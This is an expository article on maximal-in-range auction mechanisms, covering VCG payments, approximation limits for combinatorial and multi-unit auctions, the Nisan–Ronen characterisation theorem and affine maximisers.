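# Maximal-in-range mechanisms: truthful auctions that optimise over a restricted set of allocations

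## Combinatorial auctions, truthful bidding and the difficulty of finding the best allocation

A maximal-in-range mechanism is an auction for selling many items at once. It picks the best allocation from a list that the designer drew up before seeing any bids, and it charges prices that leave bidders no reason to lie. The idea belongs to algorithmic mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan, 2014) describes the tension between computational and game-theoretic constraints as the field's central challenge. The designer leaves most possible allocations off the list because the classical method, which considers all of them, is usually impossible to run.

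### The auction and its bidders

In a combinatorial auction, a seller offers m items to n bidders, who may care about combinations of items as well as individual items. Spectrum licences and airport landing slots are common examples. Each bidder i has a private valuation vᵢ, a function that gives the amount of money vᵢ(S) each set S of items is worth to that bidder. The usual assumptions are that the empty set is worth nothing, that extra items never reduce a set's value, and that bidders do not care who gets the items they miss. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, imagine a buyer who would pay $200 for a television, $150 for a video recorder, $450 for the pair and only $200 for two recorders. For this buyer, the television and the recorder are complements, while a second recorder is mostly a substitute for the first.

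An allocation gives each bidder i a set Sᵢ of items, with no item going to two bidders. Its welfare is the sum v₁(S₁) + … + vₙ(Sₙ), and the designer wants to maximise this sum rather than the seller's revenue. A bidder who receives Sᵢ and pays pᵢ has utility vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ, and will try to increase this utility even if doing so lowers total welfare.

The simplest mechanisms ask every bidder to report a valuation and then compute an allocation and payments from the reports. Such a mechanism is truthful if no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever valuations the others report. Honest bidders then need no theory about their rivals. (In protocols with several rounds one can demand more, namely that honesty be best even against behaviour that no valuation would explain.)

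### Payments that make honesty optimal

In 1961 William Vickrey described a truthful auction for a single item. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. Bidding below her value can only lose her an item she would gladly have bought at that price, and bidding above it can only win her an item for more than it is worth to her.

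Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised the idea in the early 1970s, and the result carries all three initials: VCG. The mechanism chooses an allocation a that maximises total reported value. Write W₋ᵢ(a) for the total value that the bidders other than i report for their own shares of a. Bidder i pays

pᵢ = hᵢ − W₋ᵢ(a),

where hᵢ may be any quantity that depends only on the other bidders' reports.

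This mechanism is truthful. Bidder i's utility is vᵢ(a) − pᵢ = vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a) − hᵢ. Bidder i's report cannot change hᵢ, so i wants the mechanism to choose the allocation that maximises vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a), which is total welfare according to i's true valuation and everyone else's reports. If i reports vᵢ honestly, the mechanism maximises exactly this sum over all allocations, so no other report can give i higher utility. The argument does not require the other reports to be true, and it uses the optimality of a only in the step where the mechanism maximises this sum.

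The usual choice for hᵢ is the highest total value that the others could reach if i stayed away. Each bidder then pays the amount by which her presence reduces the others' total value. An honest bidder's utility is the best welfare with her minus the best welfare without her, which is never negative. With one item, the runner-up would have won if the winner had stayed away, so the winner pays the second-highest bid. Losers pay nothing because their absence would not have changed the outcome. Vickrey's auction is therefore the one-item case of VCG.

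### Why the best allocation is out of reach

A valuation over m items consists of 2^m numbers. With thirty items, each bidder must report more than a billion numbers before the auctioneer computes anything.

Finding the best allocation is hard even when bidders have simple preferences. Suppose that the m items are identical and that each bidder is single-minded: bidder i would pay up to vᵢ for at least sᵢ copies and nothing for fewer. The seller has to choose the group of bidders with the highest total value whose demands add up to at most m. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014) point out in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* that this is the knapsack problem, with the bidders as objects, their demands as weights and m as the capacity of the sack. Knapsack is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A textbook method solves it in time proportional to n times m,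 where n is the number of bidders, but writing down m takes only about log m digits, and an auctioneer selling a billion identical units needs a running time polynomial in log m.

The problem is harder when the items differ. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show how to turn any network into an auction. Each link becomes an item, and each node becomes a single-minded bidder who offers 1 for all the links that meet at that node. Two linked nodes cannot both win, so the best allocation corresponds to the largest group of nodes with no links among them. Because that group is hard to find even approximately, they conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee welfare within a factor m^(1/2−ε) of the optimum, for any ε > 0, unless the complexity classes NP and ZPP coincide, which would be nearly as surprising as P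 = NP.

### Measuring cost and quality

An auctioneer who cannot find the optimal allocation may accept one whose welfare is close to optimal. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare the algorithm achieves, in the worst case. An algorithm with a ratio of 1 always finds an optimal allocation, and one with a ratio of 2 always achieves at least half the optimal welfare.

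Whether an algorithm is affordable depends on how it gets at the valuations. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, work with the three standard measures:

- In the value-query model the auctioneer may only ask "what is your value for this set?", and the cost is the number of questions.
- In the communication model the bidders write messages on a shared blackboard, and the cost is the number of bits. Their own calculations are free. A budget of 2^γ bits, with γ of order log m, amounts to polynomial communication.
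- In the succinct-representation model each valuation comes as a short description, such as a circuit of polynomial size that computes vᵢ(S) from S, and the cost is running time.

The first two can differ enormously. Suppose a bidder values every set of more than m/2 items at 1 and every other set at 0, except for one set of exactly m/2 items, which is also worth 1. In the communication model, the bidder can name that set. An auctioneer limited to value queries can find it only by happening to ask about it, among exponentially many candidates. Lower bounds on communication are therefore stronger results, because they hold whatever questions the auctioneer asks and however much computing power everyone has.

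### From general valuations to gross substitutes

The achievable ratio also depends on the kinds of valuation bidders may have. General valuations satisfy only the assumptions above and may contain complements of any strength. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) sets out a hierarchy of valuation classes without complements.

The widest class consists of subadditive, or complement-free, valuations, which satisfy v(A ∪ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all sets A and B. It contains the class XOS, in which each valuation is the maximum of several additive ones, as if the bidder had several possible uses for the items, each giving every item a fixed value, and chose the best use after seeing what she had won. Submodular valuations form a narrower class, in which an item adds no more value to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. This is the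 discrete form of diminishing returns. The narrowest of the four classes is gross substitutes, in which raising the prices of some items never makes the bidder drop an item whose own price has not changed.

Three items are enough to tell these classes apart.

- Let any single item be worth 2, any pair 3 and all three 5. This valuation is subadditive. It is not XOS, because a price list that gives 5 to the triple must give at least 10/3 to some pair, which is too much. It also has a hidden complementarity: a bidder who already holds one item gains 1 from either of the others and 3 from both.
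- Let one or two items be worth 2 and all three 3. This is XOS but not submodular, since the second item adds nothing and the third adds 1.
- Let the items be worth 2, 2 and 4, with a cap of 4 on the total. This is submodular. At prices 0, 1 and 2 the bidder buys the first two items. Raise the price of the first to 2 and she switches to the third alone, dropping the second although its price never moved, so the valuation fails gross substitutes.

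### What is achievable if everyone is honest

The table gives the best ratios if we ignore incentives and assume that bidders answer truthfully. Entries marked "order" are accurate up to constant factors. The exact best ratio for submodular valuations is still unknown.

| Valuations | Polynomial communication | Polynomially many value queries |
|---|---|---|
| General | order √m | order m / log m |
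| Subadditive | 2 | order √(m / log m) |
| XOS | e/(e−1), about 1.58 | order √(m / log m) |
| Submodular | between 1.22 and 1.58 | 2 or better |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |

Most of these figures appear in Qiu and Weinberg's survey of earlier work, and *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) gives the same communication ratios. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017) attributes the subadditive ratio of 2 to a protocol by Uriel Feige and a proof by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira that any better ratio takes exponential communication. For XOS, the exact ratio depends on the number of bidders, n. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018) gives it as 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n), which is 4/3 for two bidders and rises towards e/(e−1) as n grows. The lower end of the submodular range, 2e/(2e−1),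 comes from *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012).

A very simple algorithm by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham guarantees a ratio of √m for single-minded bidders. It ranks the bids by value divided by the square root of the number of items requested, then grants each bid in turn unless it clashes with an earlier winner. Suppose a winning bid of value v for a set S blocks some bids in the optimal allocation (counting the winning bid itself if it belongs to that allocation). These bids do not overlap and each contains an item of S, so there are at most |S| of them. Each ranks no higher than the winner, so its value is at most v/√|S| times the square root of its size. With at most |S| bids whose sizes add up to at most m, the square roots of the sizes add up to at most √(|S|·m). The bids are therefore worth at most v√m in total,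 and summing over all winners gives the ratio.

For submodular bidders, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan's algorithm takes the items in any order and gives each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value, given what that bidder already has. If an item adds p, the best welfare still attainable from the remaining items falls by at most 2p. At most p is lost because the bidder who held the item in the optimal allocation no longer gets it, and at most p because the recipient now has less to gain from the remaining items. Each such step adds p to the algorithm's welfare, so the final allocation achieves at least half the optimum.

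Gross substitutes valuations allow an exact solution. An auction can start all prices at zero, ask each bidder for a favourite set at the current prices, slightly raise the price of each item that more than one bidder wants, and repeat until no conflicts remain. Smaller price steps bring the result closer to the optimum, and linear programming can find the optimum exactly. VCG itself is therefore practical for this class, but for no other in the table. Qiu (2026) notes in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that maximising welfare exactly requires exponential communication for all the others.

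### VCG payments with an algorithm that misses the optimum

Outside gross substitutes, a good algorithm can still be combined with VCG payments, but the resulting mechanism is not truthful in general. Nisan and Ronen call this a VCG-based mechanism: it runs any algorithm, optimal or not, and applies the VCG payment formula to the output. For identical items, the algorithm could be one of those for knapsack, which come within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum for any chosen ε > 0.

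Their example has a single item and a deliberately bad algorithm that gives it to the second-highest bidder. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays the third-highest bid, $1 million. If Alice instead reports $1.5 million, hers becomes the second-highest bid, and she wins an item worth $2 million to her for $1 million. Bob's best reply is to bid less than Alice, say $1.2 million, after which Alice wants to go lower again. If one of them drops below $1 million, the item can go to Carol, who values it least. No report is best against everything the others might do, so the outcome depends on how well the bidders guess each other's reports.

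Nisan and Ronen mention only what the winner pays. Taken literally, with hᵢ equal to the value the same algorithm would achieve without bidder i, the formula also assigns honest Alice a payment of 1 − 1.7 = −0.7, in millions, so she receives $700,000 for losing. She still gains by lying, which brings her $1 million instead, and the extra $300,000 equals the increase in welfare when the item moves from Bob to her. The identity in the truthfulness proof, utility = vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a) − hᵢ, holds for any algorithm. In a VCG-based mechanism, a bidder therefore profits from a lie exactly when it leads the algorithm to an allocation with higher welfare, counted with her true valuation and the others' reports.

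The problem also arises with reasonable algorithms. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham consider two items, a and b, and a greedy rule that ranks bids by average price per item. Red offers 10 for a, Green 19 for both and Blue 8 for b. The rule gives a to Red and b to Blue, for a welfare of 18, although giving both items to Green would achieve 19. Without Red, the rule would have chosen Green, so the formula charges Red 19 − 8 = 11. The item is worth only 10 to her, so she would have done better to bid 9 and lose.

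One might hope to rescue a good algorithm by changing the payments. For the greedy algorithm for submodular bidders, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan show that no payments will do. Red values a at 10, b at 6 and the pair at 11. Green has one of two valuations:

| | a | b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Second valuation | 9 | 10 | 19 |

If the algorithm allocates a before b, Green gets both items at price p under the first valuation and only b at price q under the second. Truthful bidding under the first valuation requires 18 − p ≥ 10 − q, so p exceeds q by at most 8. Truthful bidding under the second requires 10 − q ≥ 19 − p, so p exceeds q by at least 9.

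The constant-factor approximation algorithms for submodular and XOS bidders are also not truthful in general (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026, *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*). With VCG payments, a bidder can gain by lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to a better allocation. An algorithm that sometimes misses the optimum is therefore still truthful with these payments if no lie can improve the allocation it finds.

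## Optimising over a restricted set of allocations

An algorithm is maximal in range if, whatever the bidders report, it outputs an allocation with the highest total reported value in a fixed set R. The designer chooses R, called the range, before seeing any reports, so no bidder can alter it. The output can still be far from optimal, because the best allocation overall may lie outside R. Within R, however, the algorithm must optimise exactly, so coming within one per cent of the best allocation in R is not enough.

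### Why the payments still work

The mechanism charges VCG payments, and the truthfulness proof for ordinary VCG carries over. Bidder i's utility is still welfare, counted with her true valuation and the others' reports, minus hᵢ. An honest report leads to an allocation that maximises this welfare over R. A lie also leads to an allocation in R, so it cannot increase her utility. Nisan and Ronen describe the mechanism as ordinary VCG in a world where R contains all possible outcomes.

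The range must not depend on the reports, because the proof compares a and a′ as members of the same set. If the range could depend on them, every algorithm would satisfy the definition, since its output is always the best allocation in the set containing only that output. Even the auction in which the second-highest bidder wins would qualify. The designer may choose the range using anything she knows beforehand, such as which licences cover neighbouring regions, but not the bids.

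The usual choice for hᵢ is now the highest total value that the others could reach within R if i were absent. The mechanism then needs n + 1 optimisations over R, one for the allocation and one per bidder for the payments. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) gives the same count for ordinary VCG. Qiu and Weinberg state that any communication protocol that finds the best allocation in R can be turned into a truthful mechanism by running it n + 1 times. The designer can therefore ignore incentives and look for a range that is easy to search and always contains a good allocation. These aims usually conflict because a richer range tends to be harder to search, although Qiu and Weinberg point out that a range can occasionally be easier to search than a smaller one inside it.

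Suppose a designer has tied four items into two pairs and will never split a pair. Three bidders report these values:

| | First pair | Second pair | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Green | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Blue | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The best allocation in the range gives the first pair to Red and the second to Green, for a total of 16. Without Red, the best total is 15, with both pairs going to Green, so Red pays 15 − 6 = 9. Without Green, the best total is also 15, with Blue getting the second pair, so Green pays 15 − 10 = 5. Without Blue, the total stays at 16, so Blue pays nothing. Red and Green each get a utility of 1. As in ordinary VCG, no honest bidder can lose money.

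The simplest useful range contains only the n allocations that give all the items to one bidder. Each bidder reports her value for the complete set, and the bidder with the highest value wins and pays the second-highest, as in Vickrey's auction. This mechanism is truthful and needs only n value queries and little computation. In any allocation at most min(n, m) bidders receive something, and none of them values her share at more than the winner's value for everything, so the approximation ratio is at most min(n, m). The ratio reaches this bound when min(n, m) bidders each want a different single item at value 1, because the optimal allocation serves them all and this mechanism serves only one.

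### The converse

Nisan and Ronen first proved in 2000 that essentially every algorithm that is truthful with VCG payments optimises over a fixed range. As stated in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2006), the theorem is that the algorithm in any truthful VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions is equivalent to a maximal-in-range algorithm. Two algorithms are equivalent if they achieve the same welfare on every input, even if their allocations differ.

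Part of this is easy to believe, since a bidder who could improve the allocation by changing her report would do so. But this rules out only the improvements that one bidder can bring about alone. An algorithm might still choose a poor allocation that would change only if several bidders changed their reports together, and then no single bidder would have a reason to lie. The proof mainly has to show that this cannot happen when the class of possible valuations is rich enough.

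Dobzinski and Nisan's version of the proof covers identical items and submodular bidders as well as general valuations. It sets every hᵢ to 0, which changes no incentives and leaves welfare alone as the bidder's utility. A profile of valuations is tie-free if no two allocations have the same total value. The class of valuations must meet two conditions:

1. Every profile has tie-free profiles arbitrarily close to it.
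2. For any allocation a and any two valuations vᵢ and wᵢ of the same bidder, the class contains a valuation zᵢ that is "a-above" both.

Here zᵢ is a-above vᵢ if a switch from vᵢ to zᵢ raises the value of a by at least as much as that of any other allocation b:

zᵢ(a) − vᵢ(a) ≥ zᵢ(b) − vᵢ(b).

General valuations meet the second condition. Let zᵢ be a very large number q for every set that contains i's share of a, and 0 for every other set. Under zᵢ, an allocation that denies i any part of this share is worth q less to her than a, and one that gives her more than the share is worth the same as a. For submodular bidders, an additive valuation with q on each item of the share and 0 on all other items has the same effect.

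Let R′ be the set of allocations that the algorithm outputs on tie-free profiles. The first step is to show that the algorithm always outputs the best allocation in R′ on those profiles. The proof uses two claims.

*Raising the current output keeps it in place.* Suppose the output at a tie-free profile w is a, and bidder i switches from wᵢ to some zᵢ that is a-above wᵢ. Then the output is still a. For suppose it became b. A bidder with valuation wᵢ does not gain by reporting zᵢ, and a bidder with valuation zᵢ does not gain by reporting wᵢ, so

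wᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a) ≥ wᵢ(b) + W₋ᵢ(b) and zᵢ(b) + W₋ᵢ(b) ≥ zᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a).

Together these give wᵢ(a) − wᵢ(b) ≥ zᵢ(a) − zᵢ(b). Since zᵢ is a-above wᵢ, the opposite inequality also holds, so all of these inequalities are equalities. But then a and b have the same total value at w, which is impossible because w is tie-free.

*If the algorithm misses the best allocation, raising a bidder's value for that allocation does not make the algorithm choose it.* Suppose a is the best allocation in R′ at a tie-free profile v, but the algorithm outputs something else. If bidder i switches to a zᵢ that is a-above vᵢ, then a is still the best allocation in R′, because its value has risen by at least as much as any other allocation's. The algorithm still does not output a. If it did, a bidder with valuation vᵢ could report zᵢ, obtain a and enjoy the higher welfare.

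Now suppose the algorithm fails at some tie-free profile v: the best allocation in R′ is a, and it outputs another. Since a belongs to R′, there is also a tie-free profile w at which it does output a. For each bidder, choose a zᵢ that is a-above both vᵢ and wᵢ. Start from w and switch the bidders to their zᵢ one at a time. The output stays at a throughout, so it is a at the profile z. Start instead from v and switch the bidders one at a time. The output is never a, so it is not a at z. This contradiction completes the argument for tie-free profiles. (The claims also need the mixed profiles along the way to be tie-free. Nisan and Ronen arrange this by adding a little noise to z.)

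For the remaining profiles, the proof uses continuity. If one bidder's valuation changes by at most δ on every allocation, the welfare that the algorithm achieves changes by at most δ, since otherwise the bidder would do better with the other report. If all n valuations change by at most δ, the welfare changes by at most nδ. The achieved welfare is therefore a continuous function of the valuations, and so is the highest welfare available in R′. The two agree on all tie-free profiles, which come arbitrarily close to every profile, so they agree everywhere.

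A small example shows why the theorem is stated in terms of equivalence. Two bidders compete for two items, and the auctioneer gives both items to whoever values the pair more. If both bidders report that everything is worthless to them, the auctioneer gives them one item each. This mechanism is truthful with VCG payments, because the split occurs only when both reports are zero, and a bidder who lies to cause it gets one item instead of two. But the algorithm is not maximal in its range, because the range includes the split and the algorithm does not choose it even when each bidder wants only the item the split would give her. The algorithm is only equivalent to the maximal-in-range algorithm that never splits the items. Equivalent algorithms differ only when there are ties and always achieve the same welfare, so they have the same approximation ratio. Dobzinski and Nisan add that a lower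 bound on the communication needed just to compute the best welfare in a range also applies to the equivalent algorithms.

The proof relies on valuations that can be arbitrarily high. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the theorem holds when valuations are bounded, and whether it holds for randomised algorithms. The continuity argument also fails if values are discrete, although the result for tie-free profiles still holds under a mild extra condition.

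### Items in the wrong hands

Suppose an item adds value to any set that one bidder might hold, and adds nothing for anyone else. Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism "reasonable" if it always gives such an item to that bidder. They prove, as a corollary, that a truthful VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions is reasonable only if it always finds the optimal allocation.

To see why, replace the mechanism's algorithm by an equivalent one that is maximal in range. If the mechanism is not always optimal, the range must lack some allocation s that hands out every item. Let each bidder value every item in her share of s at 1 and every other item at 0. Only s reaches a welfare of m, so the mechanism falls short of m, which means that some item has failed to reach the only bidder who wants it. (Nisan and Ronen let each bidder want her share all or nothing. Additive values fit their definition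 more exactly.)

Suppose the range contains only allocations that give everything to one bidder. If one bidder wants only the television and another wants only the camera, one of them gets both. Larger ranges make such anomalies rarer, but unless P = NP, every polynomial-time truthful VCG-based mechanism has them. Nisan and Ronen expected that the usual algorithms, such as greedy rules, local search and methods based on linear programming, would never fail in such easy cases. If so, none of these algorithms is truthful with VCG payments.

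Matters are worse when the mechanism buys services instead of selling goods. In Nisan and Ronen's main example, someone wants to broadcast a film over a network in which only the owner of each link knows what it costs to use. The mechanism must choose the cheapest tree of links that connects the source to all the receivers, and for each owner, some tree uses none of her links. For this and similar cost-minimisation problems, Nisan and Ronen prove that a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either optimal or "degenerate", meaning that on some inputs its cost exceeds the optimum by an arbitrarily large amount, both in absolute terms and as a multiple.

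Suppose that on some input the mechanism does not choose the cheapest tree. If one owner then raises the cost of all her links outside the cheapest tree to a huge number, the mechanism still cannot choose that tree, because an owner with the original costs would then gain by exaggerating them. The same holds as each of the other owners does this in turn. By the end, every other tree contains at least one link with a huge cost, while the cheapest tree costs the same as before.

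In an auction, a poor range can lose at most the total value available, and even the crudest range achieves a ratio of min(n, m). In cost-minimisation problems, costs have no upper limit, so restricting the range is useless for guaranteeing a ratio. Nisan and Ronen acknowledge that a degenerate mechanism might still do well by a measure other than the worst case.

### An obstacle or a design method

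Nisan and Ronen took the theorem as a reason to give up strict truthfulness. A bidder in a VCG-based mechanism lies only to help the algorithm find a better allocation, so they proposed to let her help it openly. Their "second chance" mechanism works as follows:

1. The auctioneer publishes the allocation algorithm and a time limit.
2. Each bidder submits a valuation and an appeal, which is a small program that takes everybody's reports and returns an altered set of reports.
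3. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the altered reports from each appeal.
4. Of the resulting n + 1 allocations, the auctioneer chooses the one with the highest welfare according to the original reports, and charges VCG payments for it.

Suppose a bidder values a pair of items at $3 million and either one alone at $1 million, and has noticed that the algorithm often does better if she hides her interest in single items. In a plain VCG-based mechanism, she might report $3 million for the pair and zero for each single item, but this would hurt her whenever the honest report worked better. In the second chance mechanism, she reports her true values and uses her appeal to ask the auctioneer to try the other report as well. The auctioneer then uses whichever run is better. If all the bidders are honest, the result is at least as good as the algorithm would produce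 without appeals.

This does not make honesty a dominant strategy. The mechanism uses VCG payments, so by the theorem, honest play is an equilibrium for all valuations only if the chosen allocation is always the best in the algorithm's range. Nisan and Ronen argue for a weaker property called feasible dominance, under which a bidder should be honest if she knows of no situation where another action would serve her better. They compare this to choosing a program for a match between two chess programs. Nobody can compute the best program, but a player can be content with hers if she knows of no opposing program against which she would have preferred a different one.

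Nisan and Ronen's main result concerns bidders who look for useful lies by studying the algorithm and the others' valuations, but ignore the others' appeals. If such a bidder can finish her search in the time the algorithm takes to run, she can write the search into her appeal and report honestly, provided that the time limit is a suitable constant multiple of the algorithm's running time. The auctioneer will then consider every allocation that her lie could have produced, and judge them all using her true valuation. She might still gain from lying if the lie improved the result of another bidder's appeal. Nisan and Ronen thought it unlikely that a bidder could exploit this, because so many appeals are possible, but they had not tested the mechanism on real bidders.

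Dobzinski and Nisan instead used the theorem as a guide to design. They accepted that every computationally feasible truthful VCG-based mechanism is unreasonable in the technical sense, but observed that some unreasonable mechanisms still have good approximation guarantees. Two were already in the literature, one for general valuations and one for subadditive bidders, and they added a third for identical items with a ratio of 2. Since the range is the only thing left to choose, the design question is how good the best range is for each kind of auction. Dobzinski's *Better Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions via Maximal-in-Range Algorithms?* (2007) pursues this question and notes that the technique had succeeded even where truthfulness was not a concern. For example, Sanjeev Arora's algorithm for the travelling salesman problem in the plane, which can get arbitrarily close to the shortest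 tour, is maximal in range.

According to that article, all the maximal-in-range auctions then in the literature had the same form. The designer lists the permitted sets for each bidder, the bidders report their values for the sets on their lists, and the algorithm finds the best way to give each bidder one of those sets without overlap. Such an auction needs only value queries, which limits what it can achieve for general valuations.

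The two readings differ mainly in their standard for a good mechanism. Someone running an auction may well reject a mechanism that gives a camera to a bidder with no use for it. An approximation ratio measures only the welfare lost in the worst case, so such mistakes are tolerable if the total loss is small enough. By this second standard, maximal-in-range mechanisms have done well. Qiu and Weinberg report that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication has ever beaten the best maximal-in-range mechanism of its time. But Nisan and Ronen also had reason to be pessimistic. As Qiu notes, the best of these mechanisms still fall nearly a factor of √m short of what algorithms achieve when bidders are honest.

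### Weights and bonuses

VCG payments allow one more degree of freedom. An affine maximiser has a range R, a positive weight cᵢ for each bidder and a bonus b(a), which may be negative, for each allocation a in R. The designer fixes all of these in advance. The mechanism chooses the allocation in R that maximises

b(a) + c₁v₁(a) + … + cₙvₙ(a).

With all weights equal to 1 and all bonuses 0, this is a maximal-in-range mechanism. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the payments that make the general version truthful. Bidder i pays hᵢ minus 1/cᵢ times the sum of the bonus and the other bidders' weighted values. Her utility is then the whole sum, including her own weighted value, divided by cᵢ, minus hᵢ. She therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the whole sum, which it does if she is honest.

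A reserve price is a familiar example. If "the seller keeps the item" is an allocation with a bonus of 50, the item goes to the highest bidder only if she offers more than 50, and she pays 50 or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. Weights favour particular bidders. If Alice has weight 2 and Bob weight 1, Alice wins with a value of 60 against Bob's 100, and pays 50. Even the range can be expressed as a matter of bonuses: *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) rules out an allocation by giving it an infinite cost. Nisan and Ronen's theorem carries over to this larger family. If an algorithm is truthful with the weighted payments, then on every profile without ties in the weighted sum it maximises that sum over a fixed range. (Whether truthful mechanisms exist outside the family altogether is a separate question, to which the answer depends on the valuations.)

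Weights and bonuses can serve a seller who wants to raise revenue or help small firms, but they do not improve the worst-case approximation ratio for welfare. Qiu and Weinberg prove this in an appendix by comparing an affine maximiser with the plain maximal-in-range mechanism that has the same range, R. On every input, the plain mechanism finds the allocation in R with the highest welfare. The affine maximiser also chooses from R, so its welfare can be no higher.

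It might still be cheaper to run. To rule this out, Qiu and Weinberg show that anyone who has a protocol for the affine maximiser can use it to run the plain mechanism. Each bidder i multiplies her valuation by K/cᵢ, where K is a large number, and follows the protocol as if the result were her real valuation. The weights cancel, and the protocol finds the allocation that maximises

b(a) + K · (v₁(a) + … + vₙ(a)).

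Suppose no bonus exceeds B in absolute value, and any two allocations in R with different welfare differ by at least g. With K = 3B/g, a better allocation leads a worse one by at least 3B in the second term, while the bonuses can favour the worse one by at most 2B. The protocol therefore selects an allocation with the highest welfare in R. If all values are whole numbers, g is at least 1, and the bidders can use K = 3B without consulting each other. (If B = 0 there are no bonuses to overcome, and any positive K will do.)

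The argument requires that multiplying a valuation by a constant never takes it out of its class, which holds for general, subadditive, XOS and submodular valuations. For these classes, any lower bound on the communication that maximal-in-range mechanisms need to reach a given approximation ratio also applies to affine maximisers.

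## Auctions of identical items

When all m items are identical, an allocation is a list of quantities that add up to at most m. We now write vᵢ(q) for bidder i's value for q items. Dobzinski and Nisan worked out almost exactly what restricted ranges can achieve in this auction.

If m is small, the auctioneer can do without a restricted range. She fills in a table in which s(i, k) is the highest total value that bidders 1 to i can get from k items:

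s(i, k) = max over j ≤ k of vᵢ(j) + s(i − 1, k − j).

The table has about nm entries and each takes up to m comparisons, so the number of steps grows as nm². Nisan mentions treasury bonds, online advertising slots and data packets on a communication link as goods that may come in millions or billions. With a billion items, the table would take around 10¹⁸ steps per bidder. Nisan also gives a theoretical reason to require a running time polynomial in log m. A valuation is a list of m numbers, so a method that takes m steps can read every valuation in full, which removes the problem of learning just enough about the bidders.

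The problem is easy even for huge m if each further item adds less to a bidder's value than the one before. There is then a price per item at which the bidders want exactly m items in total. The auctioneer can find this price by binary search, using a second binary search to find how many items each bidder wants at a given price. The allocation is optimal because each bidder gets the quantity that maximises her value minus what she would pay at that price, and the total price of m items is the same however the auctioneer divides them. Vickrey's original article covered this case, and ordinary VCG handles it. The problem is harder when bidders need some minimum quantity before the items are worth anything to them.

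### Rounding values and rounding quantities

The standard approximation scheme for knapsack rounds every bidder's values down to multiples of δ = εV/n, where V is the highest value that any bidder places on all m items. This leaves few distinct values, so the auctioneer can index the table by total value. For each i and each whole number w up to n²/ε, she records the smallest number of items with which bidders 1 to i can reach a total rounded value of wδ. Rounding lowers each bidder's value by less than δ, so the total loss is at most nδ = εV. The optimum is at least V, because one bidder could take everything, so the approximation ratio is at most 1/(1 − ε). The running time is polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε, which makes the algorithm a fully polynomial approximation scheme. For most practical purposes, such a scheme is as good as an exact solution.

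With VCG payments, however, the rounding algorithm is not truthful. In Nisan's example, two bidders compete for two items, and each values one item at 1.9 and both at 3.1. The best allocation gives each bidder one item, for a total welfare of 3.8. The algorithm rounds the values down to 1 and 3, so it gives both items to one bidder, who pays 3.1 and gains nothing. If one bidder instead reports a value of 3 for a single item as well as for the pair, a split is worth 3 + 1 = 4 after rounding. The algorithm then chooses the split, and that bidder pays 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2 for an item worth 1.9 to her. The algorithm is not maximal in range, because the split is in its range and has the higher welfare, but is not chosen when both bidders are honest.

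Dobzinski and Nisan point out that rounding the quantities avoids this. If the auctioneer decides in advance to sell only in lots of b items, the possible allocations depend on m, n and b but not on any bid. She can then find the best of them exactly, using the table above with lots in place of items and the bidders' true values. This allocation may be a poor approximation to the optimum, because a bidder who needs one item more than a whole number of lots has to take an extra lot, and several such bidders may no longer fit. The lots must be small enough that rounding every bidder up uses no more extra items than a single bidder can give up.

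### A mechanism with ratio 2

This consideration leads to about n² lots. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Let b = ⌊m/n²⌋. Divide the items into n² bundles of b items each, plus one remainder bundle of r = m − n²b items.
2. Ask every bidder for her value for each quantity she could receive in whole bundles, with and without the remainder.
3. Find the allocation of whole bundles with the highest total value.
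4. Charge VCG payments calculated over the same range.

The third step uses two tables. M(i, q) is the highest value that bidders 1 to i can get from at most q regular bundles, and M⁺(i, q) is the highest value they can get from at most q regular bundles and the remainder. Both are 0 when i = 0. After that,

M(i, q) = max over q′ ≤ q of vᵢ(q′b) + M(i − 1, q − q′),

and M⁺(i, q) is the larger of two numbers, depending on whether bidder i goes without the remainder or takes it:

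max over q′ ≤ q of vᵢ(q′b) + M⁺(i − 1, q − q′),

max over q′ ≤ q of vᵢ(q′b + r) + M(i − 1, q − q′).

The answer is M⁺(n, n²). The tables have about 2n³ entries, each requiring on the order of n² comparisons, so the number of steps is on the order of n⁵ regardless of m. With ten bidders and a billion items, the auctioneer makes 100 bundles of ten million and asks each bidder 100 questions.

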